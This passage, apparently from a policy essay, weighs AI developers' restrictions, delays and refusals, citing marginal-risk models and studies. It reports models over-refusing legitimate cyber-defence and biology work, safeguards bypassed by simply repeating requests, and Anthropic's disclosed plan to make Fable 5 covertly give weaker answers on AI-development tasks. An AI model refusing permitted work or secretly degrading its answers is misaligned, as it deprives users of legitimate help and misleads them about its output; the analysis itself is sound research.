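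A LessWrong reader, Archimedes, asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing", a routine gap between training runs that Anthropic had presented as a sacrifice. The company might have just finished pretraining one generation and need its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Another reader answered that employees would probably expose a fake pause. A third pointed to Anthropic's other sacrifices. One was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on pretraining, inference and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to projects including alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Moving staff is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle, but Archimedes's question is still fair, because only Anthropic knows when the run would otherwise have started and what its computers did instead.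 Investors weren't alarmed, and the shares closed almost 16% higher that day.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, probably with an international agreement. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long the alignment problem will take to solve. Six weeks is enough time to tighten access to a data centre or improve a monitor, but if Lifland is right, it is far too short to solve alignment.

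### ChatGPT's adult mode

On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman wrote that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, as part of a principle of treating adults like adults. In December OpenAI moved the launch of this "adult mode" to the first quarter of 2026, saying it wanted to get better at estimating users' ages. It began rolling out age prediction more widely in January, but in early March it postponed adult mode again, saying it wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The company doesn't appear to have set a new date.

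Estimating users' ages was an obstacle. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults, an error that would give them access to sexual conversations. OpenAI could make the system stricter, but it would then misclassify more adults as minors and ask them for identification. Many people would hesitate to link a passport to a record of their sexual conversations. Character.AI faced the same trade-off when it banned open-ended chat for minors, but a teenager it mistook for an adult would keep a service they already had rather than gain access to a new one, as at OpenAI.

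The age check could have made a good release condition. OpenAI could have set a limit on the share of minors who got through, had an outside body measure it, and launched when the system met the standard. Instead, the company changed its reasons for the delay, citing age prediction in December, other priorities in March, and later a need for more research on the long-term effects of sexual conversations and emotional attachment to chatbots. That concern is serious, and even a perfect age check wouldn't remove it, because adults can become dependent too, but it was just as serious when Altman promised the feature. OpenAI didn't specify what question the research had to answer or what result would be good enough, so adult mode no longer had a release date or any release condition that people outside the company could check.

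### Deep research and the study of persuasion

OpenAI placed a narrower limit on deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web for several minutes and writes a report with citations. Subscribers to the most expensive plan got it on 2 February 2025. In the system card, published later that month, OpenAI said it would keep the underlying model out of the API while it reconsidered how to assess the risk that AI could persuade people to change their beliefs or to act. Through the API, a customer could have built the model into software that wrote tailored arguments to thousands of people.

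The evidence of danger was modest. OpenAI rated the model a medium risk for persuasion, and its framework allowed release at that level, so the company was more cautious than its own rules required. It also acknowledged that the model was slow and expensive, which made it a poor tool for mass propaganda. A cheaper model would probably have suited a propagandist better, even if its arguments were slightly weaker.

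In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through measures such as investigating misuse and prohibiting the use of its products for political campaigning. On 26 June it released deep research models through the API, ending a restriction that had lasted about four months.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a persuasion study showing that the model was safe to release. It did visibly change how it classified the risk. This may have been reasonable, because the harm from persuasive text depends heavily on who sends it and to whom, which a laboratory test can't capture well. OpenAI had also promised only to reconsider its approach, and it did so. But the delay gave the public little information about whether the model could manipulate people at scale.

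### If the product ships unchanged

A delay can be worthwhile even if the developer eventually releases the same product. Suppose a company spends a month testing a model for dangerous abilities and finds none. The company now has evidence to support releasing it, and the tests could have found some.

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of its open-weight model for more safety tests, and it released two versions in August. To test what a criminal could do after downloading the larger one, OpenAI's researchers had trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. Even then, it stayed below the company's threshold for high capability in both areas. OpenAI was right to test this before a release it couldn't reverse. The researchers' study doesn't show how much of the work took place during the extra weeks, so the delay may account for only part of it.

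A delay can also give other people time to prepare, as Anthropic intended with Project Glasswing. Evidence that this worked has to come from outside the product, such as the number of flaws fixed. Postponing a harmful feature also prevents some harm during the delay, but that benefit ends if the feature launches unchanged.

A delay merely postpones the harm if the developer learns nothing, nobody else prepares and the risk stays the same. To rule this out, outsiders need to know that a bad result would have stopped the launch. OpenAI has one strong piece of evidence for this: it gave up the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after a bad result. Anthropic will have a chance to supply evidence in January. It has given outside evaluators, including the non-profit METR, "employee-like access" to its models. If Anthropic also let them see its security plans and training schedule, they could report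 what it had improved by the time pretraining began and whether the run had been due to start in November.

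## The argument that restriction prevents harm

A usage cap, a blocked feature and a postponed launch feel very different to a customer, but developers defend all of them by saying that they prevent harm. When the harm is misuse, that defence depends on five claims:

1. The feature enables serious harm.
2. The people likely to abuse it lack a good substitute.
3. The restriction stops those people or slows them down.
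4. The harm avoided is greater than the good lost.
5. No milder measure would work as well.

Even if a developer is right that its model helps criminals, blocking that use may achieve nothing if they can download an equally good model. The claims are also matters of degree. A block that stops half of all abusers may be worth having if it barely affects legitimate users, but not if it takes a research tool away from thousands of scientists.

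### From capability to harm

There is good evidence that AI models have dangerous abilities. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. In 2023, models could complete only cybersecurity tasks suited to someone with less than a year of experience. In 2025, they began completing tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience.

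But carrying out an attack takes more than the knowledge needed to pass a test. Someone who learns how to grow a pathogen still needs a laboratory, materials and practice. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, cite two studies in which language models didn't significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. They add that a lack of information may not be the main obstacle.

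Those studies tested models that are now far out of date, and web search is least useful for practical help such as troubleshooting. Even so, a model that beats experts on a test may not give a novice enough help to carry out a real attack. The evidence is stronger when fewer steps separate the model's output from the harm. A sexualised picture of a real person does harm as soon as someone posts it, and Grok posted its pictures itself. An attacker with a working software exploit still has to pick a target, break in and avoid detection. A list of toxic molecules is further from causing harm, because someone has to make the poison and spread it.

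### Marginal risk and substitutes

Marginal risk is the harm a feature adds beyond the harm people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues applied the idea to open-weight models, defining it as the extent to which those models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. Their method for estimating it has six steps: naming the threat and the likely attackers, describing the risk that exists without the model, describing the defences that exist without it, looking for evidence that the model adds risk, considering how easily people could defend against the added risk, and stating the assumptions. They checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

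Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws, because attackers had long used automated tools for this and defenders could use AI to find the same flaws first. They considered the marginal risk from fake sexual images substantial and hard to defend against. Photoshop had made such images possible years earlier, but people could now adapt an open model to imitate a particular person and share the adapted model with others, who needed no skill and could run it on a laptop or phone.

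Estimates like these can go out of date quickly. The low estimate for software flaws assumed that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Models such as Mythos Preview, which can write attacks as well as find flaws, have made that balance much harder to predict. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison at release can't establish how much harm an open-weight model could do later, because people can train it further and weaken its safeguards.

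Critics of restrictions often argue that if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere, a block inconveniences customers and protects nobody. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) argues that a substitute cancels out a restriction only under certain conditions. Criminals must know that the other model can help them, and they must be able to switch to it easily, which is less likely if they have to run it themselves. The two models must also be no more dangerous together than either is alone, and Williams and colleagues think this unlikely because different models have different strengths.

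A substitute also has to be good enough for what the attacker wants to do. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). An attacker who needed the skill of the best US models couldn't have got it from Kimi K3.

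The choice of baseline can hide growing risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the riskiest models already available. If developers use the second, each new model can look only slightly more dangerous than existing ones while the total risk becomes unacceptable. For example, if ten successive releases each raised the risk by 5%, the total would rise by 63%. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers also use different baselines, including human performance, their own earlier models and competitors' models, which makes their claims hard to compare.

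The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues on moral grounds that a laboratory whose poor security might start a pandemic is not excused because another laboratory is equally careless. A reader's comment shows how small a marginal risk can look when the total risk is very high. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first one built has only a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of catastrophe is then about 89%. With two developers it would be about 86%, so the third adds less than three percentage points.

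A developer can prevent only the harm that its own product adds, so marginal risk is the right measure of what its restriction achieves, but it doesn't show whether the total risk is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore argues that companies or regulators must first set a stable limit on the risk they will tolerate. It also notes that stronger defences can keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

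### Whom a restriction stops

The people a developer most wants to stop may be the best at getting around its restrictions. They can write jailbreaks, borrow an approved account or lie about their work, while honest users accept the refusal. AISI has found that safeguards are improving but still have weaknesses, and that protection varies greatly between developers and types of misuse, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. Some safeguards barely slow anyone down. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, testers simply repeated the requests a few times until it complied, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

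A restriction can prevent harm without stopping everyone. Many abusers will give up if a tool refuses or takes effort to use, and public abuse of Grok fell sharply after X imposed limits, even though some users still evaded them. A developer that runs the model on its own servers also has more than one chance to catch an abuser. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) suggests monitoring users across many requests, then investigating or restricting those who repeatedly produce suspicious material. It also recommends keeping some detection methods secret, comparing them to speed cameras, which work less well when drivers know where they are. However, secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the safeguards work.

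A small obstacle may deter thousands of casual abusers, but it won't deter a government's hackers. A developer judging whether a restriction helps therefore needs to consider attackers with different resources separately, as well as the defenders who might use the same capability.

### Whether openness helps attackers or defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, studied a similar problem: whether publishing AI research does more to help people misuse it or to help others protect against misuse. The answer depends on several factors:

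- whether attackers and defenders would get the knowledge anyway
- whether each side can understand it and put it to use
- how many more people would work on a defence after publication
- whether an effective defence exists
- how difficult or costly it is to spread that defence to everyone who needs it

These factors often favour openness about software flaws, because a company can write one patch and send it to millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same for AI research. No patch can protect people from a new toxin or stop strangers from using their photographs.

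Publishing a discovery gives the most help to people who are skilled enough to use it but wouldn't have made it themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". An intelligence agency may already have the knowledge, while a complete beginner can't apply it. Releasing a product can help more beginners than publishing a paper, because a chatbot can explain each step and do some of the work.

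Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that researchers shouldn't justify publication by saying that someone else will publish the same result. If everyone in a field relied on that excuse, nobody would hold anything back, even if they all thought publication was dangerous.

### A model of who has to wait

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and defenders. Withholding an AI model delays only those who have no other way to get a similar capability. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may be able to steal the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign alternative. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include volunteer programmers and small organisations, which often lack the money or connections to find a substitute.

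Under the starting values in Commey's model, withholding an AI model delays defenders more than sophisticated attackers. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers obtain an adequate substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so their average waits (one divided by the rate) are about 13 and 17 months. If a developer withholds an AI model for a year, there is a 39% chance that sophisticated attackers still lack a substitute at the end of it and a 50% chance that defenders do.

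Withholding can favour defenders if they find substitutes faster than attackers do. If sophisticated attackers found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 per year and defenders at 1.5, 82% of the attackers and 22% of the defenders would still lack one after a year. Releasing the model then would add about 3.7 times as much capability for attackers as for defenders, assuming it was equally useful to both. Opportunistic attackers seldom find substitutes, so a public release gives them almost its full benefit. A restriction can therefore be worthwhile even if spies and organised criminals get around it.

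Commey also calculates how likely a defender-first window is to work. The probability that a typical selected defender has working protection before sophisticated attackers find a substitute, and before the public release, is:

**μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))**

- **μ** (mu) is the rate, per year, at which selected defenders get their protection working.
- **λ** (lambda) is the rate, per year, at which sophisticated attackers get an adequate substitute.
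- **τ** (tau) is the length of the window in years.
- **e** is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

The fraction is the chance that the defender would win a race with no deadline. The part in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

Commey's starting values are μ = 2.5, which means defenders need about five months on average, and λ = 0.95. The fraction is then 2.5/3.45, or 0.72. With a window of half a year, the part in brackets is 0.82, so the defender has about a 0.60 chance of success. Doubling the window to a year raises this only to about 0.70.

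In one of Commey's examples, the window lasts a year, μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, so defenders need two years on average while attackers need three months. The fraction is 0.11 and the part in brackets is 0.99, which gives a probability of about 0.11. Even an endless window would barely raise it. If defenders also averaged three months, the probability would rise to about 0.50. Speeding up repairs can therefore help far more than extending the window, which matters for open-source projects with long backlogs of unpatched flaws.

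Commey used a fuller version of the model to compare four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each policy performed best under some of them.

| Policy | Conditions that favour it | Share of combinations where it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Severe opportunistic misuse, slow substitution by sophisticated attackers | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window, then public release | High opportunistic misuse, large benefits from giving defenders broad access | 31.3% |
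| Open weights with safeguards | Moderate opportunistic misuse | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Very low opportunistic misuse | 6.8% |

These shares depend heavily on the range of assumptions Commey chose to test, and they aren't the chances that each policy is right. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations drawn from narrower ranges, but in 32.3% of those drawn from wider ones. The benefits of release and the possible failures of controlled systems affected the ranking at least as much as the speed of substitution.

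The inputs, including the rates in the first worked example, are assumptions. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), another mathematical model of release timing, has a similar weakness because it relies on estimates from a panel of five security experts simulated by a language model.

Some evidence indicates how quickly substitutes appear. In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar estimate. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model released in November matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks.

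If attackers waited six months on average, λ would be 2 and the defender's chance in the half-year example would fall from 0.60 to about 0.50. But an attacker's wait can be shorter or longer than the gap between release dates. A spy might steal a model before its release, while a small criminal group might be unable to run one it has downloaded. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3.

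Commey's model applies more directly to releasing a model's weights than to adding a product feature. It assumes skilled attackers can remove an open model's safeguards, and it counts the inability to recall copies as a drawback of release. A company that runs a feature on its own servers can monitor it and switch it off, so a mistake is easier to correct. The model can still help a developer think about whom a blocked feature delays, but its numbers don't show whether a particular message limit or image filter is justified.

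### Weighing the harm avoided against the good lost

Anderljung and Hazell call the balance between preventing abuse and preserving legitimate use the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". They suggest first comparing the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use, then considering how well the restriction distinguishes misuse from legitimate use.

Suppose a feature receives 10,000 legitimate requests, which each do one unit of good, and ten harmful ones, which each do 500 units of harm. Without restrictions, the feature does twice as much good as harm. Now suppose a classifier blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 3% of the legitimate ones, but half of the blocked harmful requests succeed by another route. The classifier prevents 2,250 units of harm and loses 300 units of good, so it prevents 7.5 times as much harm as the good it loses. If it blocked 30% of legitimate requests instead,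 it would lose 3,000 units of good, which is more than the harm it prevents.

These numbers are invented, and a developer rarely has real ones. It may have counted false refusals in tests but not know how many attacks it prevented. Rare disasters make the problem worse, because a developer can justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough catastrophe.

Anderljung and Hazell reply in part that a developer should be willing to spend more on designing a precise restriction when the possible harm is severe. A block on dangerous virology requests may be justified, but a block on ordinary biology isn't if the company could build a better classifier. The developer also has to account for any protection people lose to the restriction. Commey reports that after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, hosted commercial models refused to analyse the attack records, so the company's investigators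 used an open-weight model.

### When milder measures might be enough

Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain in which someone gets a capability and uses it, the misuse causes harm, and other people respond. Later measures are usually better targeted because more facts are available by then. A request for ways to break into a network could come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff, while an actual break-in leaves much less doubt. This is one reason the law mostly punishes crimes rather than denying everyone the tools to commit them. By the same reasoning, developers should leave features available and rely on spam filters, removal of harmful posts and the police.

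Responding to misuse after it happens works poorly when people can't defend themselves in time or undo the damage. In 2021, two researchers altered a drug-discovery program to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, it produced more than 40,000 suspected toxins, including some that it predicted would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. Punishing someone who used such a toxin wouldn't save the victims. Anderljung and Hazell favour offering such programs only through hosted services, with an approval process for researchers who need the toxic results. But they think controls on chemicals, and on the companies that make them to order, are probably more important.

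They are more doubtful about blocking spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a personalised email to trick a particular person. Such an email can look much like ordinary marketing, so a filter strict enough to stop it would also hinder legitimate writing. The developer could instead log suspicious requests and investigate users who keep making them, which would interfere much less with everyone else.

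Developers can combine restrictions with milder measures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes combining training models to refuse harmful requests, limiting access to vetted users and using AI to strengthen society's defences. A developer should therefore ask how much protection a restriction adds to the measures already in place. The answer can change over time. For example, a block on hacking requests may be necessary only until defenders have repaired their software.

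### Harm without an attacker

Chatbots can also cause harm that users don't intend, such as dependence. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk only in terms of intentional misuse, but Shevlane and Dafoe extend their own framework to unintended harm. The argument for restriction can still apply to such harm, although most of its claims need changes.

The developer has to show that the feature causes serious harm, and a test of the model's abilities isn't enough without evidence about what happens to users. The restriction also helps only if what users do instead is better for them. Without a chatbot, a lonely user might call a friend, open a rival app or spend the evening alone.

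Williams and colleagues point out that harms such as damage to mental health tend to grow with the number of people exposed. For these harms, a competitor's unsafe product is a weaker excuse for releasing another. If one user in a thousand becomes dependent, a chatbot that attracts a million new users adds about 1,000 cases, even if a rival already offers the same thing. The number would be lower if many of those users had moved from the rival. By contrast, a second hacking tool might add few attacks if every serious criminal already had the first.

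Commey's formula for a defender-first window has no obvious use here because nobody is racing to find a substitute. Most users aren't trying to defeat the safeguards, and many may accept a default time limit. But the users most attached to a chatbot have the strongest reason to evade the limit or move to another app. A restriction could therefore work well on average without helping the people who need it most.

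The same person often experiences both the harm and the benefit, which may even come from the same conversations, so a developer weighing them also has to consider what that person wants.

This makes milder measures more promising. A criminal won't choose to give up capabilities, but a worried user might set a daily limit or turn off features that encourage long conversations. Before imposing a cap on adults, a developer should have evidence that it works better than these options. Voluntary limits are less reliable for children and people in a crisis, who may be least able to notice that they need them.

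## What usefulness is lost

To weigh the harm a restriction prevents against the usefulness it removes, a developer needs some estimate of the usefulness lost. This loss takes at least five forms. For example, a classifier may block the answer to a chemist's harmless question, or a teenager may lose a chatbot companion she had come to rely on. A developer can reduce one form of loss while making another worse.

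| Loss | What happens | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests refused | The product blocks or downgrades a harmless request | Ask experts to review a sample of blocked requests, or send the product tasks known to be harmless |
| Legitimate users excluded | Someone with a good reason to use a feature can't get it at all | Compare the people who have access with those who would benefit, including those who never applied |
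| Benefits delayed | Useful work happens later than it could have | Compare what people with early access achieved during the wait with what others achieved |
| Established uses broken | A change removes something people already relied on | Follow users before and after the change, alongside similar people it didn't affect |
| Reliability lost | A hidden limit makes answers worse without the user knowing | Run the same tasks with and without the limit |

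Outsiders can take some of these measurements, but only the developer has the records of blocked requests and rejected applications.

### Small error rates and large numbers

If a chatbot receives 100 million harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, a classifier that blocks 0.1% of the harmless requests and 95% of the harmful ones will block 100,000 harmless requests and 950 harmful ones. About 99% of the blocked requests are then harmless, and up to 100,000 people who did nothing wrong are affected. The classifier may still be worth having if one of the 950 harmful requests would have led to a serious attack.

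Longer jobs are also more likely to run into a mistaken block. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models respond to protein-design requests, points out that when an AI agent works through a series of steps, a refusal at any step ends the job. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a mistaken block, a 50-step job has about a 40% chance of at least one. At 0.1% per step, the chance is about 5%. Falling back to a weaker model helps because the job can continue.

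Anthropic has published some figures for Fable 5's classifiers, but they count correct and mistaken triggers together, so they aren't error rates. At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions, and one session can contain many requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, reports the 85% cut in biology fallbacks, but the company didn't publish the rate it started from. Both figures may be out of date, since Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions again when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

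The August update shows that many of the false refusals came from the wide safety margin Anthropic set at launch. To narrow it, the company rewrote the rules that define forbidden content, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on the new rules. It said that people asking about symptoms or laboratory results would see far fewer fallbacks, and that Fable would give doctors more help with clinical tasks. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so the 85% cut helps patients much more than it helps virologists.

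### Refusals met by defenders and biologists

People who defend computer systems use much the same vocabulary as people who attack them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three models refused to help defenders, using 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect working systems against professional hackers. All the prompts came from authorised defensive work, so every refusal was a mistake. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, but 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system, which means closing off ways to attack it, and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. They never refused to help with reading logs.

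The models refused students more often when they said they were authorised. They refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned the competition or a defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed the explanation and tried the same tasks again, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This suggests that the explanations themselves led to some of the refusals, though students may also have explained themselves mainly when asking for something that sounded risky. People trying to trick a model often pose as security researchers, so the models may have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign. Anyone can type such a claim, which is a good reason to check credentials outside the conversation, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do.

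These percentages probably don't describe current products, because the models date from 2024 and the researchers counted vague, generic answers as refusals. The pattern across tasks is more useful, because it suggests models refuse most often when defensive work most resembles an attack.

A more recent study, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), tested AI agents on two sets of biology tasks written by 14 experts. The 61 routine tasks came from published research. One is a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which is similar to work on antivenoms. The other 46 are invented requests with a danger hidden in the attached data, such as a request to produce an unnamed protein that turns out to be toxic. The agents were 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, and each had three attempts at every task.

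The combinations tested refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the dangerous ones. Nearly all refused the routine tasks more often than the dangerous ones. Most refusals came from the provider's filters, before the model began to reason about the task. OpenAI's filter stopped 40% of the routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5, while the model itself declined only 4%. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters were reacting to words such as "pathogen". Such a filter can block a researcher working on antivenom and miss a toxin in an attached file.

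This doesn't mean that biologists lose up to three-quarters of their requests, because many of the routine tasks contain alarming vocabulary. The researchers also don't claim that an ideal system would accept every task, and they didn't test Fable 5. *BioTIER* (2026) is more reassuring. Most of the 52 models it tested answered the large majority of harmless biology questions, and models could refuse dangerous questions more strictly without refusing more harmless ones. Both results could be right if models accept most ordinary biology requests and the ones they wrongly refuse are mainly those that sound dangerous.

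Refusal rates alone are also a poor way to compare models. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, changing the target from a human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. In May 2026 the 19 models they tested refused anywhere from almost none to about 95% of these 141 prompts. A model that refuses 95% of them must be refusing more than four-fifths of the versions about human proteins. The researchers therefore used a score called Youden's J:

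**J = share of high-risk prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused**

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or nothing, and a perfect score is 1. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.79, although six models refused more prompts overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at refusing high-risk prompts, so its extra refusals were of benign work. The score is an imperfect measure because the high-risk prompts also described legitimate research, and it isn't obvious that a model should refuse them.

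Some legitimate work requires dangerous material. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier can't distinguish such a project from a dangerous one by subject alone, so some legitimate requests will still be refused unless the developer also knows who is asking.

### Excluded users and delayed benefits

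When a restriction covers someone's whole profession, counting refused requests understates the loss, because people stop asking. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic has a verification programme for life scientists, but counting rejected applications would also understate how many people remain excluded, because some who would qualify never apply.

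Identity checks can exclude people in the same way. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI companions, one user said that fear of hacking or exposure led them to leave a platform that had asked them to verify their face. The platform's records might show only that the user left. To find out how common this is, a developer would have to survey people who abandon the check halfway through.

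One way to estimate the benefits lost to a delay is to compare people who have the capability with people still waiting for it. Anthropic reported in June that its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that nine of 14 protein targets had produced strong candidates. Outside biologists who put similar requests to Fable at the time got answers from the older Opus 4.8. The comparison probably overstates what an average laboratory would gain, because Anthropic's staff know the model unusually well and the company chose which results to publish.

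Designing a medicine ten times faster shortens its path to patients by much less than tenfold, because design is only part of development. If a drug takes ten years to develop and design accounts for one of them, a tenfold speed-up in design saves about 11 months. A laboratory that has to wait two months for the tool finishes about two months later. That may be a modest loss for one drug, but the same wait can affect every laboratory the restriction covers.

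### When a restriction breaks an existing use

People who have built a habit or a relationship around a product can be worse off after a restriction than if the feature had never existed. The broadest evidence comes from AI companions. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026) lists 30 changes that disrupted people's relationships with chatbots on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. They include shutdowns, new underlying models, message caps, stricter filters and Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors. Half of the changes had a safety or regulatory reason.

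For 19 of these events, the researchers analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments written from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used programs trained on mental-health forums to flag expressions of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and a word list to measure grief. To separate the effect of a change from ordinary fluctuations, they compared each community with its own earlier trend and with three forums that the changes didn't affect (on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa).

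After an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, suicidal thoughts by 11.5% and stress by 6%. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before the event, about 2.2% would have afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. The increase in stress faded slowly over the following days.

The average obscures how much the kind of change mattered. The odds of suicidal expression were about 46% higher after changes that took away something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or a form of role-play, than after changes that left the relationship intact. The odds of loneliness were about 49% higher when the company gave users no practical help, such as a way to export their conversations or temporary access to the old version.

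Developers gave users no practical help in 22 of the 30 cases and no adequate notice in 20. Five of the changes limited what users could say to a chatbot or receive from it. All five were made for safety or regulatory reasons, and none came with adequate notice. A company sometimes has to act at once, for instance if its chatbot is sexualising children, but it can still let people save their conversations, which would reduce the loss without weakening the restriction.

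Some teenagers have asked for narrower restrictions. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. Some writers accepted that platforms should block sexual material and set sensible limits for younger users, but objected to also losing emotional support and creative play. One said the app had helped them manage their mental health until an age restriction shut them out. Other posts give reasons for strong limits. They describe giving up sleep and schoolwork for a chatbot, and a bot that continued a sexual role-play after the user said they were underage.

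Adults may underestimate what teenagers would lose. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops et al., 2026) compared 1,489 posts from teenagers' forums with 139 from parents' forums. Teenagers mentioned emotional support as a benefit in 27% of their posts, and parents in 5%. Parents mentioned sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk in 47% of their posts, and teenagers in 6%. The rates for dependence were much closer, at 19% for teenagers and 16% for parents. Berkane and colleagues suggest that parents notice explicit messages and late nights, while a conversation about a quarrel with a friend looks like any other chat. A developer that relied only on parents' complaints could easily remove the emotional support along with the sexual content.

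Forum posts can't show how many users feel this way. People who write about their chatbot are probably more attached to it than most, and someone who was relieved to stop has little reason to post. Ages on Reddit are guesses, and the program that Namvarpour and colleagues used missed about a quarter of the teenage posts in a test. Most of the changes that Do and colleagues included had already provoked documented complaints, which probably makes disruptions look more harmful than they usually are.

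Forum posts also don't measure anyone's health. A forum's language can become more anxious because anxious members post more, even if nobody's condition has changed. The 14-day window leaves out the long-term effects that matter most for a safety restriction. A user who grieves for two weeks might be sleeping better three months later, or might have moved to an app with fewer safeguards. To measure these effects, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, including those who never post.

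### Fable 5's hidden limits

All the restrictions described so far are visible to the people they affect. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed a hidden one on page 13 of the system card. The company would make Fable less effective at tasks involved in developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. Users whose questions set off the hacking or biology classifiers would be told that a weaker model had answered. For AI development, however, the safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and Fable would "not fall back to a different model", according to the original text quoted by Willison (2026).

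Fable itself would still answer, but less well. Anthropic listed several ways to weaken its answers, including changing the user's prompt, altering the model's internal activity, and retraining a small part of the model. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The original card ruled out switching to a weaker model, although some coverage, including *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), described the hidden limit that way.

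Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) explains why the company wanted a limit. Anthropic feared speeding up AI development, and especially helping other developers build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this danger was. Its terms of service ban building competing models, but the ban wouldn't stop the developers most willing to break it. A spokesperson later added a national security reason, telling Fortune that Anthropic didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips.

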